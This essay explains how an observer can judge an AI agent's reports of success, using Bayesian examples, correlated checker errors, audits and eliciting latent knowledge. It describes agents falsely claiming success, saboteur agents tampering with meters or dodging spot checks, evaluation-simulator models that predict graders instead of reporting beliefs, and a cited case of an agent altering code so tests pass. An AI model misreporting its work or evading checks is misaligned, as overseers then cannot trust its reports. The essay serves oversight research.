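Osimani and Landes find that one instrument can still be better than two in their model, but in fewer cases than in the earlier ones. More varied evidence is stronger in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. Landes (2020) gives the boundary for their model in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*. Two instruments are better whenever a positive result from a reliable instrument has a higher likelihood ratio than one from a biased instrument. One instrument can be better only if the "biased" kind separates true from false at least as well as the "reliable" kind, which would be an unusual form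 of bias. With the stuck meter, two instruments are better, because its "closed" has a ratio of 1 and a working meter's has 47.5.

### Two different claims from one source

Pieces of evidence can also differ in which consequence of a hypothesis they test. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find that checking a second consequence can support the hypothesis less than checking the first one again, even when the sources are fairly trustworthy. In one of their examples, a second positive report makes the hypothesis less likely than it was after the first.

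In a medical case that would fit their numbers, a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each of two symptoms appears in 33% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it, and the symptoms are otherwise unrelated. An assistant examines the patient and reports whether each symptom is present. The assistant has a 75% chance of being reliable and never wrong. An unreliable assistant has a 33% chance of saying "present" about everything and a 67% chance of saying "absent" about everything.

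The probability of disease rises to 79% if the assistant says that the first symptom is present, then falls to 67% if the assistant says that the second is present too. Only about 11% of people with the disease have both symptoms, so the doctor should suspect that this assistant says "present" about everything. The probability that the assistant does this rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

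A second assistant removes most of the problem. The first two figures below come from Claveau and Grenier, and the others follow from the same model if the assistants' faults are independent.

| Two positive reports | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| One assistant, two different symptoms | 67% |
| One assistant, the same symptom twice | 79% |
| Two assistants, one symptom each | 93% |
| Two assistants, the same symptom | 94% |

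Changing the assistant raises the probability by at least 15 percentage points. Changing the symptom lowers it in both cases, though only slightly with two assistants. Claveau and Grenier show that this drop can happen only when a consequence is less likely to be present if the hypothesis is true than to be absent if the hypothesis is false. Rare symptoms and many medical screening tests have this property.

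They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. For someone checking on an agent, the exceptions in this example matter less than where the reports come from. An agent that reports the valve closed, the pipe dry, the pump healthy and the alarm tested has made four claims through one channel. If it would be unusual for all four to go well, a report that they did is a reason to check.

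### Sources that are partly independent

Most pairs of sources are only partly independent. OPERA and ICARUS shared a beam, and two inspectors may share an employer. Claveau devised a measure that runs from full dependence to full independence and found that, in parts of that range, more independence made the evidence weaker. According to his later paper with Grenier, this happened only when each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and few observers would choose to rely on such a source.

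Landes found that the measure produces negative probabilities for some settings. For example, if a source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable and an unreliable one has a 90% chance of always saying yes, the measure can give a probability of −0.03% that one source is reliable and the other always says yes. Some of Claveau's counterexamples involve no negative probabilities, so this fault alone doesn't invalidate them. Landes also offers a simpler measure that never produces negative probabilities. Under that measure, more independence always strengthens the evidence in Claveau's model, but Bovens and Hartmann's original counterexample still holds.

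Landes's measure, λ, can be interpreted as the probability that the reliability of each source is independent of the other's. With probability 1 − λ, a single cause determines the reliability of both, so they are either both reliable or both unreliable.

This can be applied to the valve. Suppose the observer sends an inspector to look at it after the agent has reported success. The inspector, like the agent, has a 10% chance of being compromised. An honest inspector reports the valve's state correctly, and a compromised one says "closed" whatever the state. The probability that both are compromised is then 0.1 − 0.09λ, and the belief that the valve is closed after both have said so is

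**0.72 / (0.82 − 0.0891λ)**

| λ | Both compromised | Odds that the valve is closed | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7.2 to 1 | 0.878 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 13 to 1 | 0.928 |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 36 to 1 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 1% | 66 to 1 | 0.985 |

At λ = 0, the inspector catches only the agent's honest mistakes, so the belief cannot exceed 0.878, the level a perfectly careful agent would reach alone. At λ = 1, the inspector's confirmation multiplies the odds by 10.

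The table also shows that a little dependence lowers the odds sharply. A one-in-ten chance that a single cause governs both people cuts the odds from 66 to 36, almost in half. Going from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0 lowers the odds much less, because most of the weight the inspector adds is already lost at λ = 0.5.

The observer should therefore look for any single cause that could make both people's reports unreliable, such as a manager who pays them both by the completed job or a tablet they share for recording findings. An inspector from another company who checks the valve with the plant's drawings and without the agent's report removes several such causes at once, while adding three more inspectors from the agent's own team may remove none.

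## Several automated checkers that make the same mistakes

Running more programs to check an agent's work is often cheap, so developers can have several automated checkers examine each result and accept it only if they all pass it.

Using several checkers works extremely well if they err independently. If each checker passes a false success with probability β, then m checkers all pass it with probability βᵐ. When β is 0.1, three checkers let through 0.1% of false successes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the matching rule for belief, in which each independent check that a result passes multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Three checkers with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds by 1,000 if they never rejected a real success.

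Now suppose that all the checkers miss the same fraction b of false successes, perhaps because they read the same incomplete log. They err independently on the rest. The share that gets past all of them is

**b + (1 − b)βᵐ**

| Number of checkers | False successes passed, b = 0 | False successes passed, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

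When the checkers share errors, three of them pass 5.1% of false successes instead of 0.1%, and adding more of the same kind can't bring that below 5%. The likelihood ratio of a unanimous pass therefore can't exceed 1/b, or 20. The flow meter's "closed" reading has a ratio of 47.5, so it is stronger evidence than a unanimous pass from any number of these checkers.

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, derives this formula for AI models that review one another's claims. He concludes that an observer who needs a lower error rate than b allows has to add something new, such as another source of evidence, a human expert or a formal proof.

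Extra checkers can weaken the evidence from a unanimous pass, because they also reject real successes. If each checker independently rejects 5% of real successes, a unanimous pass has a likelihood ratio of 16.8 with three checkers but only 12 with ten. The seven additional checkers catch almost no more false successes, and they reject another 26% of the real ones.

### Programs written separately

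Software engineers ran into shared errors decades ago. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and a voting procedure compares the outputs. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether 27 programs written from one set of requirements failed independently. According to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, they ran each program on a million tests and found that many failed on the same inputs. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

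*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) gives a likely cause. Programmers who start from the same ambiguous specification, and who learned from similar materials, tend to misread it in the same way. The paper also notes later work by Hatton showing that several versions can be worth having even if they aren't independent. This is consistent with the table above, where going from one checker to three still cuts false successes from 14.5% to 5.1%.

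Programs written by AI models have the same problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems. A majority vote among three or five programs achieved 43% or 44% of the improvement it would have produced if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

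### Why later checks add less

The formula with b divides false successes into those that every checker misses and those that each checker is equally likely to catch. Real cases probably vary more gradually. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives each false success its own probability of passing a check.

Suppose 50 obvious false successes each have a 10% chance of passing a check and 50 subtle ones each have a 90% chance. The first check passes about 5 obvious and 45 subtle cases, so it removes half. Because most of the remaining cases are subtle, the second check leaves about 41 and the third about 36. Someone who measured the checker's average pass rate of 50% and assumed the three checks were independent would have expected only 12 or 13 to remain.

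Han proves that each additional check adds less evidence than the one before unless all false successes are equally hard to catch. If q is the probability that a given false success passes one check, the odds of a real success after k passes are the prior odds divided by the average of qᵏ. As k grows, the false successes with high q dominate that average.

He measures the dependence by the correlation between two verdicts on the same false success. The table uses his example, in which the observer starts at even odds, a check passes 30% of false successes on average, and the correlation is 0.3.

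| Checks passed | Belief if the checks were independent | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check gives as much evidence as the observer expects, but by the fifth, an observer who assumes the checks are independent underestimates the error rate by a factor of about 20. In this example, going from five checks to ten cuts the remaining errors only from 4.7% to 1.8%. If the checks were independent, it would cut them by a factor of about 400. If some false successes pass every check, the observer's belief levels off below certainty, as in the formula with b.

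The table assumes that checkers never reject a real success. Han's results change without this assumption. In one example, a check passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The probability that a surviving answer is correct rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. Few correct answers in this example are almost certain to pass each check, so a long series of checks eliminates correct answers faster than it does the most convincing wrong ones.

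The theory also assumes that every check has the same chance of passing a given case and that the verdicts are otherwise independent. These assumptions fit repeated runs of one checker better than they fit a mixture of different models. Han tested his methods only on synthetic data generated from the theory, so the tests support his calculations but don't measure how strongly real checkers' errors are correlated.

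Estimating the correlation takes only two verdicts on each of many false successes. These false successes have to be the agent's own, because a checker may be good at catching planted errors but bad at catching the kind the agent makes. The ceiling is harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per case were too few to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were enough.

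### How many checkers a group is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is left in a sample whose members resemble each other. For n checkers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges nine language models from seven families were equivalent to. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

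Agreement among all nine models was weaker evidence than it seemed. They all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%).

Part of this may come from the task, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and an "error" on those items may be a defensible answer. However, the effective number was also 2.0 on a different task, where models chose the better of two responses.

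The same formula can describe one checker marking several answers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small Qwen2.5 model answer each of 24,998 mathematical questions eight times, with an automatic checker marking every answer. The checker's errors within each group of eight had a correlation of 0.53. The effective number was therefore

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70

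Answers written as fractions or square roots had strongly correlated errors, while answers with units attached had almost none. This suggests the checker consistently mishandled certain formats. But harder questions may also have produced more errors throughout a group, and Xin doesn't separate the two causes. The result is a reason not to treat eight marked attempts as independent tests of the checker, though it doesn't measure how much using eight different checkers would help.

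#### Counting the cases that everyone misses

Even with an accurate correlation, the observer can't determine how large b is. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of false success and three checkers, each of which misses two kinds.

| Kind of false success | Checkers that miss it at plant A | Checkers that miss it at plant B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Second | 1 and 3 | 1 |
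| Third | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | none | 3 |

At both plants, each checker misses half of the false successes, and any two checkers both miss a quarter. The pairwise correlations are therefore the same at both plants. But the three checkers together catch every false success at plant A and miss a quarter of them at plant B.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how often a large group of models fails together. On 17 of 330 mathematical problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), all 67 models from 21 providers were wrong, so choosing among their answers could not have produced a right one. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only about 2% of problems.

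An observer should therefore count the known failures that get past every checker, not just those that get past each pair. The sample may need to be large. If none of 60 known failures gets past all three checkers, b could still be almost 5%. Showing that b is below 1% would take about 300 known failures, again with none getting past all three.

Checkers that make the same mistake may outvote one that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

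### Agents that check their own work

An agent that checks its own result is particularly likely to repeat the mistakes it made in producing it. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six AI models questions about medical images, then had each model judge in a new session whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

A model might accept its own wrong answers only because it is lenient and accepts most wrong answers. To test for this, Jin and colleagues had every model judge the same wrong answers from all six models without telling it which model had produced them. After accounting for differences in how lenient the models were and how hard their errors were to spot, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the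 comparable errors from other models would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a study of solutions to hard mathematical problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at spotting errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's poor result on its own work may therefore reflect errors that were harder to find, rather than favouritism.

Hiding the original answer doesn't solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues had models answer questions again without seeing their original wrong answers, the models gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. Similarly, the desktop checker described earlier never saw the agent's report but still passed about 90% of imperfect results.

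Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then look for that detail in a session that contained neither answer. In an early test, this overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. A more developed version cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged independently of the original answer. Most of the models were small, so larger ones might benefit more or less.

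Agents that can run programs have better ways to test their work, but many of their errors still remain. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through the command line. They recreated each agent's first complete solution, ran the official test on it and compared the result with the agent's own check.

The agents checked their solutions 99.53% of the time. They detected 61.43% of the incorrect ones and fixed about half of those. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. On these averages, a correct solution was about 2.3 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, so a pass raised the probability of correctness from about 31% to 52%.

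The agents had good reason to keep checking, because the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete version and the final one, and 92.65% of the errors they reported were real. But an observer shouldn't treat an agent's "I tested it and found no problems" as confirmation from a second source.

### What the remedies cost

We can use the valve example to roughly compare remedies. Out of 1,000 jobs, the agents falsely report success in 109. Three checkers with β = 0.1 and b = 0.05 would pass 5.6 of these false reports. Suppose they also pass all 720 true reports, and the observer then adds one of the following checks.

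| Added check | False reports that still pass | Cost per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | None |
| A fourth checker with the same shared errors | 5.5 | 726 more automated checks |
| A different model that catches half of the shared errors | 2.7 | 726 more automated checks |
| The flow meter | 0.1 | Maintaining the meter, and 36 false alarms |
| An inspector's visit to a random 40% of valves that passed | 3.3 | 290 visits |

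These figures assume that the different model raises no false alarms and that the inspector never errs. They also assume that the meter's errors are unrelated to the checkers' and that the agent can't tamper with it.

#### A different model

The "half" in the third row is a guess, and you can't work out the real figure from knowing which companies made the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

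A stronger checker may miss fewer errors, but it may also reject correct solutions. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a small Qwen model solve difficult mathematical problems and another model check its solutions. A cheap checker passed 42% of the wrong solutions, and a stronger one passed only about 5%. But the stronger checker rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the correct ones. A system that sends every rejected problem to an expensive model would pay for that model on nearly half of the problems.

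False alarms also take time to investigate. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one reviewing model found 40.0% of the errors in code written by another model, but only 35.6% of the errors it reported were real.

#### A different source of information

Three different models that read the agent's log will all miss a bypass pipe that the log doesn't mention. Giving one of them a live camera picture of the cut pipe might help more than replacing it with a better model. But the picture has to be relevant to the same success condition, and somebody has to install and maintain the camera.

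#### A deterministic reading of the state

A deterministic check is a program that applies fixed rules to the actual result, for example by reading the invoice row in the database. Persuasive wording in the agent's report can't change the outcome of the check. Each run uses few resources, but somebody has to write the rules, and the program can check only what it can read.

A deterministic checker repeats its errors, so a program that overlooks the amount in an invoice row will do so every time it runs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automated checkers used to train AI models. They found rule-based programs that rejected correct answers in unexpected formats and software tests that accepted incorrect programs. Whether a checker tends to accept too much or reject too much depends on what it checks and who built it, so a deterministic checker is not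 necessarily accurate.

#### Random audits

In an audit, somebody finds out the true outcome for a random sample of results, including ones that every checker passed. An audit can uncover errors that the checkers share, but it is slow when those errors are rare. In the valve example, somebody making the 290 visits would find only about two open valves.

Rajput and colleagues compared audits with additional checkers in a computer simulation. A simple program sorted items into ten classes, and a checker approved every answer in one region, right or wrong. The program learned from the answers that the checker rejected. After eight rounds, 25% of the answers that reached users were still wrong. Four checkers with separately placed blind regions reduced this to 14%, but required four checks per answer. Auditing a random 40% of items and adding the mistakes to the training data reduced it only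 to 22%, because the checker could already judge most of the audited items.

Rajput and colleagues caution that the figures from this simulation depend on how they built it. The advantage of four checkers depends especially on their blind regions being independent. The researchers could assume this independence in a simulation, but real models often lack it.

Audits can also reveal that the checkers are failing, a use that the comparison leaves out. Rajput and colleagues also retrained a real model on corrections to the answers that a checker had rejected. The checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. They ran the training only once, but the gap is too large to dismiss as chance. An audit of 100 random answers would have found about 14 to 32 errors, depending on the round, instead of the 3 implied by the checker's estimate.

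## When report and reading disagree, and when to check at all

Suppose the agent reports that the valve is closed and the flow meter reads "open". With the original numbers, the valve is about 75% likely to be open. That calculation allows for only two explanations, a false report and a meter error, but an observer at a real plant has at least four to consider.

| Explanation | What happened to the valve | What would reveal it |
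|---|---|---|
| False report | It is still open | Another channel also shows it open |
| Faulty reading | It is closed, and the meter is wrong | Another channel shows it closed |
| Result not yet visible | It is closed, and the pipe is still draining | A later reading shows no flow |
| Wrongly written success condition | It is closed, and water arrives through a bypass pipe | The instruction does not match the purpose of the job |

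### Finding the cause

Unless the water is already doing damage, the observer should start by reading the meter again later, because this takes almost no effort. If there was a one in five chance that the observer looked before the pipe had drained, a closed valve would produce an "open" reading 24% of the time instead of 5%, and the probability that the valve is closed would be 62%.

The observer should keep the first reading and not mention it to the agent yet. An agent that hears about the mismatch could go back and close the valve. A later reading would then be accurate, but it would seem to confirm a report that was false when the agent made it. A saboteur who was warned could also tamper with the meter.

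If the meter still reads "open", the observer should try another path, such as the position sensor on the valve. If the sensor has the same error rates as the meter, their errors are independent, and the agent can't reach either device, then a sensor reading of "open" raises the probability that the valve is open to 98%. Under the same assumptions, a reading of "closed" makes the valve 94% likely to be closed, and the observer has to explain why the meter registers flow when the valve is probably closed. The meter may be faulty, or both devices may be right because water is flowing through a bypass pipe.

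That possibility leads to the success condition, which is best left until last because an observer who already knows the reading may be tempted to rewrite the condition until the result passes.

A bad condition can do damage if nobody questions it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents series of 20 requests on real software projects and graded each request with hidden tests. In one run, Claude Fable 5 had to add a function. It ran the project's tests and two failed, because they expected a colon that an earlier request had told the agent to leave out. The agent had no memory of that request because it had since started a new conversation. It mistook the failures for a bug, added the colon and reported that all 87 tests passed. The change broke two features that had been correct.

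In auditing, the PCAOB calls this kind of mismatch a confirmation exception, meaning that a reply from a bank or customer differs from what the company told the auditor. The auditor has to decide whether it indicates an error in the accounts, a weakness in the company's controls, or both, which generally involves examining information from outside the company. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505 External Confirmations* (2011), New Zealand's version of the international standard, similarly requires auditors to investigate every exception. If they doubt the reply itself, they must get further evidence, for example by telephoning the bank to ask whether it sent the email.

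### Grading again before calling a report false

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied similar caution to AI agents. They compared five models' claims of success with the results on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by programs. A recorded failing score could mean that the agent's claim was false or that the grading had gone wrong, so they reran each grading program on the files the agent had left and called a claim false only if the new result contradicted it. They could not rerun the program for 11 tasks, so they left those claims unconfirmed.

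On the other 97 tasks, the earlier models each made between 17 (Claude Opus 5) and 55 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) confirmed false claims. Three newer models made fewer, from 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 13 for Grok 4.7.

These counts use a strict standard: a claim of success is false if the work earned only partial credit. Sediqin and colleagues therefore separated false claims that hid a concrete defect, such as a missing file, from milder overclaiming. Only 26 of Sonnet 4.6's 55 false claims involved such a defect, compared with 38 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 40, so counting only these claims reverses the order of the two models.

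Across the five models, the new grades also changed 36 of 102 recorded passes to failures and 8 of about 215 recorded failures to passes. An agent that claimed success in one of those 8 runs would have looked dishonest to anyone who relied on the original score. The new grade could be wrong too, for instance if the saved files lack something that the first grading had.

Running the same grader again is closer to repeating the first check than to making an independent one. The graders gave identical verdicts five times out of five, so they would repeat any mistake in their rules. To look for badly written conditions, Sediqin and colleagues had a language model sort the graders' checks by what they protect. A run could be excused if it failed only a check on packaging, such as a file's name, and the instructions had not specified that detail. No run qualified, because every candidate also had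 wrong values.

Asking the agent to repeat the task would test its reliability, not whether the reported success was real. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 tasks five times, 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model, moved between pass, partial credit and fail. One Gemini run had a perfect score on record, but all five repeats scored zero. The repeats are a good reason not to rely on Gemini for the next such task, but they don't show that its first success was false.

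### What a mismatch does to trust

A report of success followed by an "open" reading can arise in three ways in the valve example:

- honest agent, valve closed, meter wrong: 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.036
- honest agent, valve open by mistake: 0.009 × 0.98 = 0.0088
- compromised agent, valve open: 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098

The probability that the agent is compromised is therefore

**0.098 / (0.036 + 0.0088 + 0.098) = 0.686**

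It was 0.10 before the job and 0.12 after the report. Trust has fallen from 0.90 to 0.31 because a compromised agent produces this combination far more often than an honest one.

The lower figure also applies to the agent's other work. If the agent's condition doesn't change between jobs and it reports closing another valve, the observer's probability that the valve is closed should now be only 0.27, instead of 0.869. The same is true of an earlier valve that the observer accepted on the agent's word, so one mismatch is a reason to check earlier jobs. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must likewise revise their risk assessment and change the planned work when evidence contradicts the basis of the original assessment. XRB adds that an unreliable reply may itself be a sign of fraud.

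How far trust in the agent should fall depends on the cause of the disagreement, which is another reason to look for it. If someone visits the valve and finds it open, the probability that the agent is compromised rises to 0.92. If they find it closed, that proves the agent honest, as any checked success does in this example. With the one in five chance of an early reading used above, the probability that the agent is compromised would be 0.35, about half what it would be without that chance. This is because a slow-draining pipe would make an honest agent's report look false too.

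### What to tell the agent

An observer who is fairly sure that the job failed may send the agent back to fix it. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much it helps to tell the agent what went wrong. They took requests that agents had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests, told the agent that external verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair its work. In another version, the message also named the failing tests.

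| Model | Conversation | Repaired after "verification failed" | Repaired after the tests were named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Continued | 30.0% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Continued | 29.5% | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | 16.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | New | 12.6% | 37.1% |

When agents were told only that they had failed, they needed about three rounds in continued conversations to match what naming the tests achieved in one. In new conversations, four rounds brought Opus 5.5 to only 28.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol to 14.4%. Without the test names, an agent has to search all of its work for a mistake it has already missed once.

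Giving the agent more detail about a failure has drawbacks. In about 12% of rounds in new conversations, repairs with named tests broke something that had been working. After the bare message, the rate was 7.2% for Opus 5.5 and 4.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An agent that is given a test's name also learns what the observer reads. A compromised agent could then satisfy only that test, so the observer should describe the failure but keep some readings private for the final check.

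Rejecting an agent's correct work can also cause harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the needless repair rounds in continued conversations left it correct. In new conversations, where they rejected one correct submission in ten, between 3.5% and 11.4% of the needless rounds broke a passing test, depending on the model. Taking a second reading before rejecting the work would avoid some of this damage.

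### When a check is worth its cost

A check has value only if its result could change what the observer does. Suppose that the observer will rely on the valve unless the meter reads "open", in which case they will have the job redone. After a report of success, the valve is open with probability 0.131 and closed with probability 0.869. The check can then help or hurt:

- It catches a false success with probability 0.131 × 0.98 = 0.129.
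- It causes a finished job to be redone with probability 0.869 × 0.05 = 0.043.

Write L for the loss from acting on a false success and D for the cost of redoing a finished job. L leaves out the cost of redoing an unfinished job, which somebody has to pay sooner or later anyway. Checking pays if its cost is below

**0.129 × L − 0.043 × D**

If an open valve would cause $10,000 of flood damage and redoing the job costs $200, a check is worth up to about $1,280. If the damage would be only $500, the check is worth about $56. When the damage would be less than about a third of the cost of redoing the job, even a free check would do more harm than good if the observer redid the job after every "open" reading.

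After an "open" reading, sending someone to check may be cheaper than redoing the job. The observer would pay for a visit after 17.2% of success reports, so the last term becomes 0.172 times the cost of a visit.

The value of the check falls quickly if the agent can influence the meter. The 0.129 would drop to 0.070 if half of compromised agents could control the meter, and to 0.011 if all of them could. In the $10,000 case, the check would be worth about $100 instead of $1,280 if all of them could.

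The value of a check also depends on trust. At a trust of 0.99, the rule becomes 0.024 × L − 0.049 × D, so high trust is a sound reason to skip checking cheap jobs. For the $10,000 flood, a check would still be worth about $230. These figures assume that t is accurate, and an observer who overestimates it will also skip checks that would have been worth making.

### Spot checks

If checking every job costs too much, the observer can check a random 10%. A false report then has a 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098 chance of discovery, and 20 false reports all escape with probability

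**(1 − 0.098)²⁰ = 0.13**

The observer therefore has an 87% chance of catching at least one of the 20. Checking 14% of jobs would raise this to 95%.

The calculation assumes that the agent can't tell which jobs the observer will check. If a saboteur can recognise half of the checked jobs beforehand and does those properly, the chance that 20 false reports on other jobs all go undetected rises to 0.35. The observer can prevent this by choosing the jobs at random after the agent has reported, as long as the results can still be read then.

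Spot checks do little to protect individual jobs. On average, they catch about one in ten false reports, and the observer relies on nearly all the rest. Spot checks are better for finding out whether an agent can be trusted with further work.

Spot checks can also discourage deliberate false reports. An operator who gains a fixed amount from each false report has no reason to make one if the penalty for getting caught is more than about ten times that gain. Penalties can't deter a fault such as a stuck relay, but spot checks can still find it.

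### States that no channel can read

Everything so far assumes that some channel can show whether the job succeeded. Sometimes none can, as when an agent says it has fixed a seal inside a pump that nobody can open. If the agent knows more than the observer, being able to ask it and get an honest answer would be useful.

For AI systems, this is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and others posed in 2021. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define it as finding a way to train a capable AI system that honestly reports its beliefs. A variable is observable for someone if they have direct access to its value when they make a decision, and latent if they don't. The difficult questions are about variables that are latent for the trainers, because they can't compare the system's answers with the truth.

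Here "honest" means something different from what it meant in the valve example. An answer is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, and truthful if that value is correct. A referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful.

Rewarding an agent for true answers may not make it report its real beliefs. The reward depends on what an evaluator believes, so the agent could learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

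For example, suppose developers train a model to report whether valves are closed, and grade its answers using a flow meter. During training, the pumps are always running and the meter is always right. An honest model and an evaluation simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward, so a perfect training record is equally likely from either. Later, a pump stops while a valve is open, and the meter shows no flow. If the honest model can detect that the valve is open, it reports that. The simulator answers "closed", because that is what someone reading the meter would conclude. Its report then agrees with the meter reading, but both wrongly indicate that the valve is closed.

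Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training.

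The proof shows only that an honest agent cannot be guaranteed. The second result establishes that a simulator may emerge, but not how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that have some way to prefer the honest agent, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from tools that examine a model's internal workings. Real training methods may also favour one agent over the other, although nothing in the proof suggests that they would favour the honest one.

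The setting also simplifies reality by assuming that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. The first result further assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing in the world except the reward, and it covers almost all such settings. Dropping these assumptions would probably make the problem harder, since an agent may have no concept that matches the question.

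Observers can try to separate the two kinds of agent by using cases where the usual evaluator is wrong but somebody knows the truth. For example, they might switch off a pump, leave the valve open and ask the model whether the valve is open or closed. An answer of "closed" would be strong evidence that the model was predicting the meter. An answer of "open" would rule that out, but the model could still be predicting someone who can see both the meter and the valve. It would then give the wrong answer wherever that person would be mistaken.

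#### Reading the consequences

A state that nobody can observe may still affect things that people can observe. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers worked out its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle observed it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. The planet had been latent for everyone until then, so the example also shows that better instruments can make a state readable.

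The observer can treat a consequence like any other reading. Suppose the report has left them with a belief of 0.869 that the pump's seal is sound, the same as for the valve. A sound seal never leaks, and a bad one leaks within a month 60% of the time (the numbers are invented). A month without a leak has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and raises the belief to 0.94. This works only if the agent can't hide a leak, for example by mopping up before anyone looks.

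Waiting longer helps only up to a point. If one bad seal in ten would never leak in ordinary use, the ratio can't rise above 10, or the belief above 0.985, however many months the seal stays dry. The remaining doubt matters if the seal has to hold in an emergency at much higher pressure than in ordinary use. The observer could test the pump at that pressure beforehand, somewhere a leak would do no harm.

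If no reading or test available to the observer would differ between a sound seal and a bad one, the observer's belief has to stay at 0.869, however often the agent repeats its report. The observer can still reduce the loss from a failure, for example by putting a tray under the pump.
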